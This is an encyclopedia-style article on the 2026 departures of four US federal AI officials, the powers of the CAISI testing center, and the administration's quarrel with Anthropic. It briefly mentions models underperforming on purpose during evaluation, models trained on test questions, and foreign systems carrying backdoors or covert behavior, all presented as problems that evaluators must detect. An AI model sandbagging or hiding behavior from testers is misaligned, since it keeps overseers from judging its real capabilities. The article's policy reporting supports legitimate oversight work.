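# Departures of senior Trump administration AI officials in 2026

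## The federal AI posts and who left them

Four people left senior AI posts in the United States government between March and July 2026. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, stepped down as White House "AI czar" in March. Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, lost the job of director of a federal AI testing center in April, within days of getting it. Sriram Krishnan, the senior AI policy adviser in the White House, announced in early June that he would leave at the end of the month. Chris Fall, who succeeded Burns as director, resigned on July 20.

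Sacks and Krishnan advised the president and worked on all areas of AI policy. Burns and Fall were chosen to run a technical office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced AI models with the consent of the companies that make them. None of the four could, on his own authority, stop a company from releasing a model.

### Who could decide what

At the start of 2026, no single federal agency was in charge of AI. Several White House offices advised and coordinated, and the Commerce Department did the testing and held most of the important legal powers.

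"Czar" is Washington slang for an official the president names to coordinate one subject across the government. No statute creates an AI czar, the Senate does not confirm one, and the title carries no legal power. Trump picked Sacks in December 2024 to "guide policy for the Administration in Artificial Intelligence and Cryptocurrency", according to Fortune's *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* (2024). A czar can help write an executive order, but only the president can sign it, and a czar who wants something from a department has to persuade its secretary. Sacks had the access to Trump that makes such a job useful. He was at Trump's side in the Oval Office when Trump revoked many of the Biden administration's AI measures three days into the new term, according to The Information.

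Krishnan's post was also purely advisory and needed no Senate vote. The two men had more influence than their formal powers suggest. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, published in June 2026, described them as key architects of the administration's AI agenda. With Ryan Baasch of the White House's National Economic Council, they lobbied Congress and pushed for federal preemption, meaning national rules that would override state AI laws.

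The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) has a firmer legal footing. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 made it the coordinator of federal AI research, and its director requires Senate confirmation. The Senate confirmed Michael Kratsios on March 25, 2025. *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (House Science Committee, 2026), the charter for a January hearing at which Kratsios was the only witness, says OSTP led the writing of the AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 strategy, and oversees how agencies carry it out. *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026) says Krishnan also shaped the plan. Much of the plan consists of recommendations to agencies that have their own heads and budgets. OSTP can convene those agencies and press them to act, but it has no power to license, inspect or fine an AI company.

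The National Cyber Director, a post that Sean Cairncross held in 2026, also requires Senate confirmation. Congress created the office in January 2021 to advise the president on cybersecurity and coordinate the agencies responsible for it. AI became a large part of that work once frontier models, the most capable models available at a given time, raised fears of serious cyberattacks. Agencies' roles in responding to AI were unsettled. The Treasury does not oversee AI testing, but unnamed sources told Axios in June that Cairncross thought it had become too involved in the response. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough.

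The power to compel a company belonged to the Commerce Department, led by Secretary Howard Lutnick, another Senate-confirmed official. Commerce administers export controls, which legally restrict supplying a technology to foreign persons or countries. Lutnick used them against Anthropic in a June 2026 letter that had more legal force than anything Sacks, Krishnan, Burns or Fall could have issued. Axios judged that this had in effect created a licensing regime that could reach other AI developers.

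Lutnick oversees the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards and has no regulatory role. Its director needs Senate confirmation. NIST (2026) announced in July that Arvind Raman, until then dean of engineering at Purdue University, had become its eighteenth director. CAISI is part of NIST, but the Commerce Department can choose or replace CAISI's director without congressional approval.

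CAISI can decide how to test a model that a company offers it and can recommend good practice, but it cannot demand a model or delay a release. Its authority "rests on voluntary cooperation rather than law", according to The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration set up the center in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Elizabeth Kelly was its first director. In 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named more leaders, including Paul Christiano as head of AI safety and Mark Latonero as head of international engagement, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

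Lutnick renamed and restructured the institute in June 2025. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The charge was odd, because the institute was part of a non-regulatory agency and had no means of limiting anyone. The Next Web interpreted the removal of "safety" from the name as a sign of a preference for light-touch rules, which is probably right about the politics. But the renamed center still tested for dangerous capabilities, and this became one of its two main jobs.

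CAISI makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security. Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The center also evaluates foreign systems, and is supposed to find out how capable they are, how widely people are adopting them, and whether they contain backdoors or other covert behavior. Johnson reported in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that the center began informal testing with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic early in the Trump administration, checking their models for offensive hacking skills and for the help they might give someone building a biological or nuclear weapon.

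CAISI's other job is supporting standards. It works with the rest of NIST, particularly the Information Technology Laboratory, to write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry draft voluntary standards. It also represents American interests abroad, where Lutnick wanted it to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and to secure American dominance of international AI standards. Besides these two jobs, CAISI is the industry's main government contact for testing and joint research.

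A month later, the AI Action Plan expanded CAISI's duties. It called for CAISI to lead the evaluation of frontier models for national security risks, now including those from radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It also gave CAISI a role in building up the federal response to AI incidents, setting technical standards for high-security data centers and collecting intelligence on advanced foreign AI projects. The plan called for recruiting top AI researchers to CAISI and other agencies.

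No statute authorized CAISI. The House Science Committee passed a bill in 2024 to authorize a similar center, and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has called for making CAISI a permanent unit of NIST, according to MeriTalk's report on Fall's exit. Without such a law, a commerce secretary can rename or redirect the center at will. By October 2026 it had yet another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

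### The four departures

| Person | Post | Date of departure (2026) | Time in post | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | White House AI and crypto czar | March | About 14 months | Changed role, to co-chair of an outside advisory council |
| Collin Burns | Director of CAISI | April | Four days by most accounts | Removed |
| Sriram Krishnan | Senior AI policy adviser, White House | Announced June 6, effective at the end of June | About 17 months | Resigned, to start an AI policy institution outside government |
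| Chris Fall | Director of CAISI | July 20 | About three months | Resigned |

"Departure" fits Sacks only loosely. He was a special government employee, a temporary status limited to 130 days, and he told Bloomberg in March that he had used them up, according to QOSHE's *David Sacks says he's no longer White House AI, crypto czar*, a repost of a story in The Hill. The limit counts only days worked, so 130 days could stretch over more than a year. He then became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). Trump had already said in December 2024 that Sacks would lead that council, so he was giving up one of two roles.

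*Senior AI Advisor to Leave Trump Administration* (Brady, 2026) dates Krishnan's appointment to 2024, but Trump's second term did not begin until January 20, 2025. Krishnan's 17 months of service are counted from that date.

It is uncertain whether Burns ever properly held the post. The Next Web wrote that the administration pushed him out after four days over his ties to Anthropic. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* relayed a Washington Post report that he was asked to resign, which implies that he held the post. But Mitchell (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported on April 23 in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that Burns was still going through onboarding when Commerce selected Fall. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve, a phrase that suits a candidate better than an outgoing director. The accounts can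 be reconciled if the four days were part of the onboarding. In every version the administration made the decision, so Burns was removed whether or not he had become director.

Fall's exit is the best documented. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation on the record and named Raman as acting director until it finds a permanent one. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, placed Fall's selection in late April, which gives a tenure of just under three months. In Axios' *Scoop*, an unnamed Commerce official said that the appointment was always meant to be temporary and that Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks.

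### Two, three or four

Most news reports in July counted three departures, but they did not all name the same three people. The Next Web described the departures of Fall, Burns and Sacks as a run of turnover across Washington's AI ranks. It left out Krishnan, who had announced his exit only six weeks earlier and arguably did more to shape national AI policy than Burns. There is no obvious reason to count Sacks, a White House adviser, but not Krishnan. Including him brings the total to four.

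Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* also counted three departures, but in a narrower category, reporting that the administration had lost "its third artificial intelligence testing chief in about a year". The article names only two, Burns and Fall. Kelly is unlikely to be the third, because she left the institute in February 2025, some 17 months before Fall resigned, and Sacks never ran a testing office. MeriTalk counted only CAISI directors who had left in the previous three months, and found two. That count is correct, though it is unclear whether Burns had formally started.

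The count of four covers only people who either headed CAISI or advised the president directly on AI as their main job. Axios reported in June that Thomas Lind, head of policy and senior adviser to Cairncross, also planned to leave. Lind ranked below the other four, and his exit would bring the total to five.

### Who ran CAISI before Burns

One version of the count of three comes from a mistake. *特朗普新任命的“AI沙皇”辞职，白宫AI战略再生变数*, by 张 in the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn, reported that Sacks led CAISI before Burns, while he was White House AI and crypto czar. The headline also confuses the two posts, calling Fall Trump's newly appointed "AI czar".

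Sacks worked in the White House and did not run CAISI, which belongs to the Commerce Department. In his 2025 statement, Lutnick kept the center inside NIST, and NIST (2025) repeated this in its announcements that June. The July articles in The Next Web and Straight Arrow News identify Sacks as a White House figure and Burns as Fall's predecessor at the center. The error probably arose when a hurried translator mistook a list of Fall, his predecessor Burns, and then Sacks for a line of succession in one office.

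Kelly directed the center under its old name, but it is harder to say who ran it between the renaming in June 2025 and the choice of Burns in April 2026. Axios, The Next Web, Straight Arrow News, MeriTalk and CyberScoop named no director for those months in their coverage of Fall's resignation. NIST's *Our Leadership Team* lists Craig Burkhardt, appointed deputy director in January 2025, as acting head of NIST until a confirmed director arrived. Raman took the oath as director on June 30, 2026. Burkhardt was therefore responsible for the agency that housed CAISI throughout the months between the renaming and the choice of Burns, and he answered to Lutnick. It is unclear whether he also managed the center day to day or left that to someone on its staff.

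## David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan leave the White House

Sacks and Krishnan both came to Washington from venture capital, and Sacks recruited Krishnan. Sacks co-founded the investment firm Craft Ventures in 2017. Krishnan worked at Microsoft, Facebook, Snap and Twitter before becoming a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz. *Sriram Krishnan*, a Milken Institute biography, places his government post in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, but in practice he worked under Sacks.

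### What the two advisers did

Their best-known work was the AI Action Plan of July 2025. Krishnan led the drafting, according to 金融界's *特朗普前AI顾问斯里拉姆・克里希南拟募集5亿美元AI风投基金* (2026), a Chinese version of an article in The Information. He described the plan's three aims at a Politico conference two months after its release, according to Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile by a group that tracks officials' ties to industry. The aims were for the United States to be able to build the data centers and power supply that AI needs, for American companies to have the resources to make the leading models, and for the rest of the world to use American AI instead of Chinese models or chips.

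Both men wanted a single set of national rules in place of state AI laws. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told the federal government to challenge those laws. Brady called Krishnan instrumental in crafting it, and Krishnan attended the signing in the Oval Office. But an executive order cannot cancel a state law, and overriding them all would take an act of Congress. The White House therefore published the National AI Policy Framework in March 2026, which set out the legislation it wanted from Congress. Ryan Baasch, an aide to Sacks, played a critical role in devising it, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).

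When discussing regulation, Krishnan liked to quote Sacks's advice about American technology companies, "let them cook". Sacks was harsher about companies that asked for rules. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. At an AI summit in India in 2026, Krishnan told the European Union to worry less about governance and "doomerism", a dismissive word for fear of AI catastrophe.

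Although Krishnan was one of the administration's leading advocates of light regulation, he helped arrange government testing of AI models a month before he announced his exit. In May 2026, he helped broker an agreement under which Google, Microsoft and xAI would give the government early access to their models, with 30 days to assess capabilities and security risks before release, according to Constantin. The agreement was voluntary, so it did not contradict his public position.

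### Sacks reaches his limit

Sacks announced his exit in a Bloomberg Television interview on March 26, 2026. He said his time as a special government employee had ended and that he would co-chair PCAST, Nandita Bose of Reuters reported that day. An administration official confirmed the move to The Daily Signal.

The 130-day limit he cited covers any period of 365 consecutive days, and a day counts if the employee receives pay for it or does more than trivial work, according to a September letter from Senator Warren's office (2025) that asked about Sacks's count. The limit matters because these temporary employees work under looser ethics rules than regular staff, and private employers may pay them for time they spend on government work. Sacks had also obtained ethics waivers that let him keep financial stakes in AI and crypto companies while he shaped policy on both.

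But the limit does not fully explain why he gave up the job for good. It covers a rolling one-year period, so the days he worked in spring 2025 would have started to drop out of the count in spring 2026. He could perhaps have taken a break and come back. He could also have sought a regular government job, which would have meant stricter ethics rules. The limit required him to stop or change his status, but he and Trump at least partly chose the move to an advisory council.

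That gap left room for speculation about Iran. Earlier in March, Sacks had said on the *All-In* podcast, which he co-hosts, that the United States should "declare victory and get out" of its war there, then only a few weeks old. He described ways the war could get worse, including attacks on oil infrastructure and desalination plants and the possible use of a nuclear weapon by Israel. Prominent administration figures rarely called for an end to the war. In response, Trump told reporters that Sacks had not spoken to him about it.

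When Bloomberg asked about the podcast, Sacks said he was not on the foreign policy or national security team and had given a personal view. internetunblock's *David Sacks is done as AI czar*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, noted that Sacks did not directly address why he was leaving now or whether the remarks had played a part. Bose mentioned the remarks in the same report as the exit but did not connect the two. Neither article cited an official, named or unnamed, who said Sacks had lost his job because of the war. Only the timing supports that explanation, and two facts count against it. Trump had chosen Sacks to lead PCAST in December 2024, long before the war, and he kept taking Sacks's advice afterwards.

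PCAST was formally a step down, because the council studies subjects and sends recommendations to the president but makes no policy. Its effect has varied widely. Under President Obama it produced 36 reports in eight years, two of which led to concrete policy changes. In Trump's first term, the administration took nearly three years to name the council's first members, and the council then had little effect.

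The first 15 members of the 2026 council included Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Larry Ellison of Oracle and the investor Marc Andreessen. Sacks co-chaired the council with Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP. Sacks said he could now advise on a wider range of technology, including chips, quantum computing and nuclear power. He also intended to keep working for the national framework because, he said, 50 states were "regulating this in 50 different ways". TechCrunch expected him to be much further from the center of power.

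### An adviser without an office

Trump had planned to sign an executive order on May 21 that would create a voluntary review of frontier models. Companies would have given federal agencies their models up to 90 days before release, so the agencies could look for dangerous capabilities and for weaknesses that hackers might exploit. Trump called off the ceremony when some of the invited executives were already on their way to Washington.

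Sacks, Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had called Trump between Wednesday evening and Thursday morning to warn that the review could slow AI development, according to The Decoder, citing the Washington Post and Politico. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that the callers had won over the White House by appealing to sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff. Kahn (2026) also wrote in Fortune that Sacks and Zuckerberg played a key role in the lobbying.

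Trump did not mention the calls when he explained the delay on the record. "I didn't like certain aspects of it. I postponed it," he said, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026). He added that he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. OpenAI supported the order, and Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that technology companies broadly favored model testing. A source told Axios that practical doubts remained, including whether a company that had given the government a model for 90 days could also share it with allied countries that wanted to run their own safety tests.

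Sacks's success lasted 12 days. On June 2 Trump signed a new version, which asked companies for up to 30 days of access instead of 90. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, treated even this as a sharp change of direction. The 30 days matched the period in the deal Krishnan had helped broker in May. Sacks and his allies did not stop the government from asking for models before release. They can probably claim some credit for the shorter period, though none of the accounts shows who proposed it.

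After that, Sacks argued mostly in public. On June 8 he told Fox Business that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and could lose its lead through overregulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). Later that month, the Commerce Department's export controls on Anthropic divided the president's allies in the technology industry. *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (Axios, 2026) quoted Sacks's warning that limiting access to the best American models could undercut the strategy Trump had announced a year earlier. Sacks was openly criticizing the administration's direction, which would have been awkward for him to do as czar.

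In September Sacks agreed with Trump again. He told Anthropic and OpenAI that they could slow down if they wanted to, but should stop asking the government for something in return. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reported that he wanted AI companies to be disciplined by product liability law, which lets injured people sue manufacturers, rather than by a system of government approvals. He also told CBS News that public fear of AI was "becoming a panic". Within days Trump said the idea that superintelligent AI might threaten human existence was a hoax. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reported that Sacks suggested the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, which had set off new calls for AI reform, was "orchestrated".

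The headline of that interview, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, called Sacks a "top Trump adviser on AI" almost six months after he had given up the czar's job. The description was accurate, since a co-chair of PCAST advises the president, but it doesn't show much about how often Trump listened to him. The best evidence of his influence is still the canceled ceremony in May, though most of it comes from unnamed sources.

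### Krishnan's exit and his plans

Krishnan announced his departure on X on Saturday, June 6, four days after Trump signed the testing order. He wrote that he would leave at the end of the month and, after a break, help to "tackle some of the large challenges facing America on AI". He thanked Trump, saying that without him "we would not be leading in the AI race". The news agency ANI's *White House AI Adviser Krishnan to Step Down* (2026) reported that he listed the action plan and the national framework among his achievements.

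*White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave post*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, noted that Krishnan gave no reason for leaving. The story also mentioned two developments that fit poorly with light-touch policy, the June 2 order and Trump's interest in having the government acquire stakes in AI companies, but it did not say that Krishnan objected to either.

金融界 went further in October, writing that Krishnan decided to leave because of the trouble the administration's permissive approach had run into after April, when Anthropic released Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities. It gave no source, and the article is a translation, in which a phrase such as "came as" can easily become "came from". Krishnan's part in the May testing deal also makes it less likely that he left in protest at testing. An ordinary motive is at least as likely, since three people told The Information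 that before joining the government he had considered starting his own investment fund.

In June, though, Krishnan was expected to stay in policy. Constantin wrote that he planned an outside institution through which he would continue to influence AI policy, and Sacks said that Krishnan would remain an "outside adviser" to the administration. In mid-June, Mullick (2026) wrote in *Sriram Krishnan's next move fuels AI speculation* that Krishnan himself had yet to disclose his plans and that people were guessing at a policy organization, a return to investing or a senior job in the industry.

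In October, The Information's *Ex-Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishnan Targets Raising a $500 Million Venture Fund* described Krishnan's plans, citing three people familiar with the matter. The fund would invest in growth-stage and later-stage companies, and Krishnan, as its only general partner, would make the investment decisions. It would favor American companies working on national security and cybersecurity, especially those that could form partnerships with the government, as aerospace companies do with NASA. Possible backers included university endowments. The fund had no launch date in early October, but one of the sources said Krishnan wanted to begin investing before the end of the year.

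The October report did not mention a policy institution. Krishnan may still intend to found one, and the fund's stated purpose of strengthening America's technological lead overlaps with what he had promised in June. But a fund exists to make money for its investors, and one potential backer valued his policymaking experience because it could help companies deal with complicated regulation. Sacks took a similar path. Craft Ventures, where he had remained a partner throughout, was seeking $1 billion for a new fund.

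### Who held the influence in mid-June

No one person immediately took over all of the two men's work. Axios reported in mid-June that influence had passed to a wider group of officials, most of whom also had other jobs.

Baasch, at the National Economic Council, was the closest they had to a successor. Axios described him as carrying the torch for Sacks and Krishnan inside the White House. He had worked with both on the effort to override state laws and continued it after they left. But he was a deputy to the council's director, Kevin Hassett, and had neither Sacks's fame nor his direct access to the president.

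Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gained the most. Sources told Axios that his standing had suffered because he went off message in television interviews and lacked a firm grasp of his department's jurisdiction. The export controls on Anthropic improved his standing. Within a week he was leading meetings at the G7 summit on widening access to advanced models and standing beside Trump at a press conference. "He's fixing a problem. He's not being a problem," a senior administration official said. Meanwhile, Chris Fall, who worked for him as director of CAISI, held technical meetings in Washington.

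Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, was influential more because people trusted him than because of his jurisdiction. Amazon took its concerns about safety problems at Anthropic to him. One source called him "the more reasonable actor" compared with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who was openly disdainful of Anthropic. Another said that banks, other private companies and operators of critical infrastructure regarded Bessent as sober-minded. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, did not usually deal with AI policy, but she became involved when Bessent told her what Mythos might do to the financial sector. She then helped reopen talks between the White House and Anthropic.

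Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had the clearest formal claim to the security work and was also holding technical meetings. Sources told Axios that he and Bessent were already at odds over how far the Treasury should be involved and how urgently Cairncross was acting, and that the latest dispute with Anthropic had made the conflict worse. Cairncross's office did not respond to Axios. The White House spokesperson Liz Huston said on the record that Bessent, Cairncross and the rest of the president's team were "working closely together", a routine response that does little to settle the matter. However, every detail of the clash comes from anonymous sources, some of whom may have wanted to help one side.

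Thomas Lind, Cairncross's head of policy, was also about to leave. Axios judged that his exit would further reduce the administration's technical expertise. Lind later joined OpenAI's national security team. Sihao Huang, a senior official at OSTP, went to Anthropic to lead its strategy on frontier computing power. In 2026, the two companies at the center of the government's testing program had therefore each hired a recent White House adviser on AI.

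The new arrangement included several senior officials. Lutnick and Bessent ran departments, and Wiles had more control over the president's time than Sacks ever did. But it had no one whose main job was AI and who could settle disputes between departments. Sacks had been able to take disagreements to Trump and argue for one consistent position. After Krishnan left, the official closest to filling that role was Baasch, who was two levels below the president.

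### Lost advocates or the same policy

One reading is that the administration lost its main advocates of light regulation and then began to regulate. In July The Information published *Trump's AI Agenda Collides With Reality*, which blamed staff turnover, turf battles and clashing views for upending the administration's anti-regulation vision. Several decisions fit this reading. Between Sacks's exit and the end of June, Trump signed the testing order and Lutnick put export controls on Anthropic. During the summer, officials circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory organization, through which frontier AI companies would write and enforce their own rules. Senior officials met almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026).

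The order of events weakens this reading. Mythos came out in April, after Sacks had left, and frightened bankers and intelligence agencies as well as the White House. The Information itself gave that fear as a reason for the change, together with a public turn against AI that had led hundreds of states, cities and counties to pass moratoriums on data centers. Krishnan was still on the staff when Trump signed the testing order, so his exit cannot explain it. Sacks might have resisted more effectively from inside, where he could have fought the draft for weeks instead of making his case in the last hours before a ceremony. But he would still have faced officials worried about Mythos.

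The other reading is that the policy survived and other people carried it on. Baasch's role supports this, and so do the decisions themselves. The testing order left companies free to refuse, and the review period was two-thirds shorter in the June text than in the May draft. By August the plan for a self-regulatory body had run into trouble, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In September Trump ruled out any slowdown of AI development and promised to form an "AI Force", CBS News reported in *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*. Most of that position is consistent with Sacks's own views.

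The export controls do not fit the idea of continuity, because they were compulsory and aimed at a single American company, and Sacks attacked the reasoning behind such limits. The campaign against state laws had softened too. In May, people with knowledge of the matter told Semafor that the White House had given OpenAI approval to seek state AI regulation, although the December order had threatened states that passed such laws.

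On balance, the second reading explains more. Trump still preferred voluntary arrangements, as he and Sacks had from the start, but he made exceptions when a particular model alarmed people he trusted. The advisers' exits made those exceptions easier, because fewer people in the White House were there to argue against them, but the exits did not cause the alarm. The policy did not depend on the advisers' successor, Baasch, either. Axios reported on September 25 that Baasch would leave at the end of the month for a private-sector job, and the same newsletter described Trump as having "little inclination to pursue AI safeguards".

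## Two CAISI directors in three months: Collin Burns and Chris Fall

The Commerce Department twice had to find a new head for CAISI, its AI testing center, while influence over AI policy shifted inside the White House. It first chose Collin Burns, a machine learning researcher who had worked at two of the companies whose models CAISI tests. It then replaced him with Chris Fall, a manager of government science programs whose published career history includes no AI company.

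### A researcher from the companies under test

Burns had worked on measuring AI systems before he joined any company. He helped create MMLU, a 2020 multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. AI developers used it for years to compare their language models.

At OpenAI, Burns was the first author of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a paper on how people could supervise an AI system more capable than themselves. No such system existed, so Burns and his colleagues used a weak model in place of the human supervisor. They trained a model about as capable as GPT-2, an early OpenAI system, to do a task, then trained the much stronger GPT-4 on the weaker model's labels for new examples, including the wrong ones. GPT-4 outperformed the weaker model, although it could have learned to copy that model's mistakes. On language tasks, when the researchers also encouraged GPT-4 to stick to its own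 confident answers, it performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It still did worse than a GPT-4 trained on correct labels, and the method worked less well for teaching a model to predict which chatbot answers people prefer.

CAISI faces a similar problem. Its staff have to judge models that may be better than they are at hacking or biology, and need ways to tell when a model has given a wrong answer or has not made a full effort.

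Burns moved to Anthropic in December 2024, according to the LinkedIn profile that MeriTalk consulted. His title was member of technical staff, which shows little about what he worked on because Anthropic gives it to many kinds of researchers and engineers. He had been there for about 16 months when the Commerce Department chose him to run CAISI.

### Chosen and dropped in a week

The Washington Post reported that Burns started work on Monday, April 20, and that officials asked him to resign that Thursday. The paper's unnamed sources said this was because he had worked at Anthropic and because nobody had told senior White House figures about the appointment beforehand. MeriTalk, summarizing the Post's article, wrote that the White House acted after it realized who his previous employer was.

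Burns's public profile showed his employer. If the Post's sources are right, the Commerce Department and the White House failed to communicate. The job's low formal standing may have contributed, because the president did not have to nominate anyone and his staff therefore had no set occasion to vet the candidate beforehand.

Mitchell, who covers the White House for the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, published a milder version of the story that same Thursday, a day before the Post's article. Her sources said Commerce chose Fall while Burns was still onboarding. She reported no intervention by the White House. A department official told her only that Commerce had decided to move in a different direction.

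A correction at the end of Mitchell's article shows that the first version described Burns as leaving CAISI, which would mean that he had already joined it. It is unclear who prompted the change. Commerce had a reason to want it, since dropping a candidate is less embarrassing than firing a director, but Mitchell may have learned more after publishing. She repeated the onboarding version in July.

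In both accounts, Commerce picked Burns, and the administration changed its mind before he could do any substantial work. Neither account describes him as leaving by choice or doing anything wrong. Mitchell also treated his time at Anthropic as what made the appointment significant, though she did not call it the reason for the reversal. The accounts differ on whether he had formally started, who reversed the decision, and why.

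The Post's version of who reversed the decision and why is more convincing. Commerce gave no real reason, and "a different direction" is roughly what a department would say if the White House had overruled it. The department presumably knew Burns's career when it chose him, so something must have changed within a few days. An objection from the White House is the only explanation in any of these accounts, but the Post did not name its sources and no official has confirmed it.

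Three later accounts of Burns's removal add little, since none offers a new source for what happened that week. In an August letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote that Burns was ousted four days into his tenure and that many people blamed the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. His footnote cites the Post and a PCMag article. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an analysis from the early summer, also said the White House stepped in after four days, but attributed the removal only "in part" to antipathy toward Anthropic. In November the Associated Press wrote that the director "was hired and then fired within days", in a story ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

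Commerce told Mitchell about Fall's appointment on April 23, the day before the Post reported Burns's removal. MeriTalk wrote in July that Fall joined CAISI a week after the Post's report, which misleadingly suggests that the center had no leader for that week. MeriTalk probably dated his arrival from the day a NIST spokesperson confirmed the appointment to its reporter.

### The quarrel with Anthropic

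Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports that the administration's dispute with Anthropic began earlier in 2026, when talks broke down over how the Pentagon could use the company's models in classified settings. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries, and the two sides went to court.

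The government was divided over Anthropic even in the week it dropped Burns. Mitchell noted an Axios report that the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects government networks, was already using Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given only about 40 organizations access to the model because of its hacking abilities. On April 29, six days after Commerce announced Fall as director, Axios reported that the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the supply chain designation and adopt Anthropic's newest models, including Mythos.

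The White House objected to a former Anthropic employee while looking for a way to use Anthropic's best product. A government can consistently buy a company's software and not want one of the company's former employees to judge it. But the two positions make it hard to believe that officials regarded everything connected with Anthropic as a security threat, as the designation implied.

### Who is able to test a frontier model

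Burns's removal exposed a problem that will face anyone who runs CAISI. Testing frontier models takes unusual skills, and most people who have them learned them at the companies that build the models, since few other places have both the models and the computing power. Testers have to know how to get the best performance out of a model, because a careless test can make a dangerous system look harmless. They also have to notice when a model was trained on the test questions or is performing below its ability.

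CAISI already depended on such people. Transformer described it as a small office that many think has some of the best technical talent in Washington. Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, previously led work at OpenAI on making models behave as their developers intend.

The government had meanwhile made it harder to build its own expertise. The White House reported in October 2024 that it had hired 250 AI practitioners. Four months later, according to Lawfare, a site on law and national security, the new administration planned to dismiss 497 probationary employees at NIST. Probationary employees are mostly recent hires with weak job protection, so dismissing them affects new offices most, and CAISI's predecessor was little more than a year old.

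Funding is another obstacle. ABC News put CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth that of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. Transformer put CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. By Transformer's count, the British institute has almost six times as much funding and more than three times as many staff. The companies CAISI tests have far larger budgets and can pay a sought-after researcher far more than any federal salary.

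The case against hiring from those companies is serious. A director from Anthropic would oversee tests of Anthropic's models and its competitors'. He might own shares in the company or hope to return to it. Even without a financial interest, he would probably share his former colleagues' views about which dangers matter most. David Sacks, the former AI czar, had accused Anthropic of using such views to shape regulation in its favor. Rival companies would also have to trust a recent employee of a competitor with their unreleased models and CAISI's findings about those models' flaws. CAISI cannot compel anyone to cooperate, so a company that distrusted the director could stop sending models.

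Federal ethics rules deal with part of this. An official generally may not work on a matter that affects his own finances unless he gets a waiver. For a year after leaving an employer, he is also supposed to avoid matters in which that employer is a party, unless an ethics official allows it. These rules would have protected CAISI's tests from the most obvious bias. But without special permission, Burns might have had to leave his deputies to evaluate Mythos, the model that most worried Washington in the spring of 2026.

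Defenders of hiring from the industry can answer that if the government rules out everyone who has worked at a leading AI company, it will have to rely more on the companies' own reports about their models. The companies have a greater conflict of interest than any former employee. A biased director could also do only limited damage. CAISI does not license models, so its director cannot approve a dangerous one or keep a competitor's off the market. The staff run the tests, and if the center publishes its methods and results, outside researchers can catch a slanted evaluation.

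In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. Fewer people can check unpublished assessments, so the director's independence matters more.

The choice of a director also raises the question of political independence. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press in November that the hope was to have "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" carry out policy. Burns came close to that description, except for his employer. The ABC News story also described critics' fear that officials might alter or mute the center's findings in deference to the technology industry. A director with no industry ties could still give in to White House pressure to do the same.

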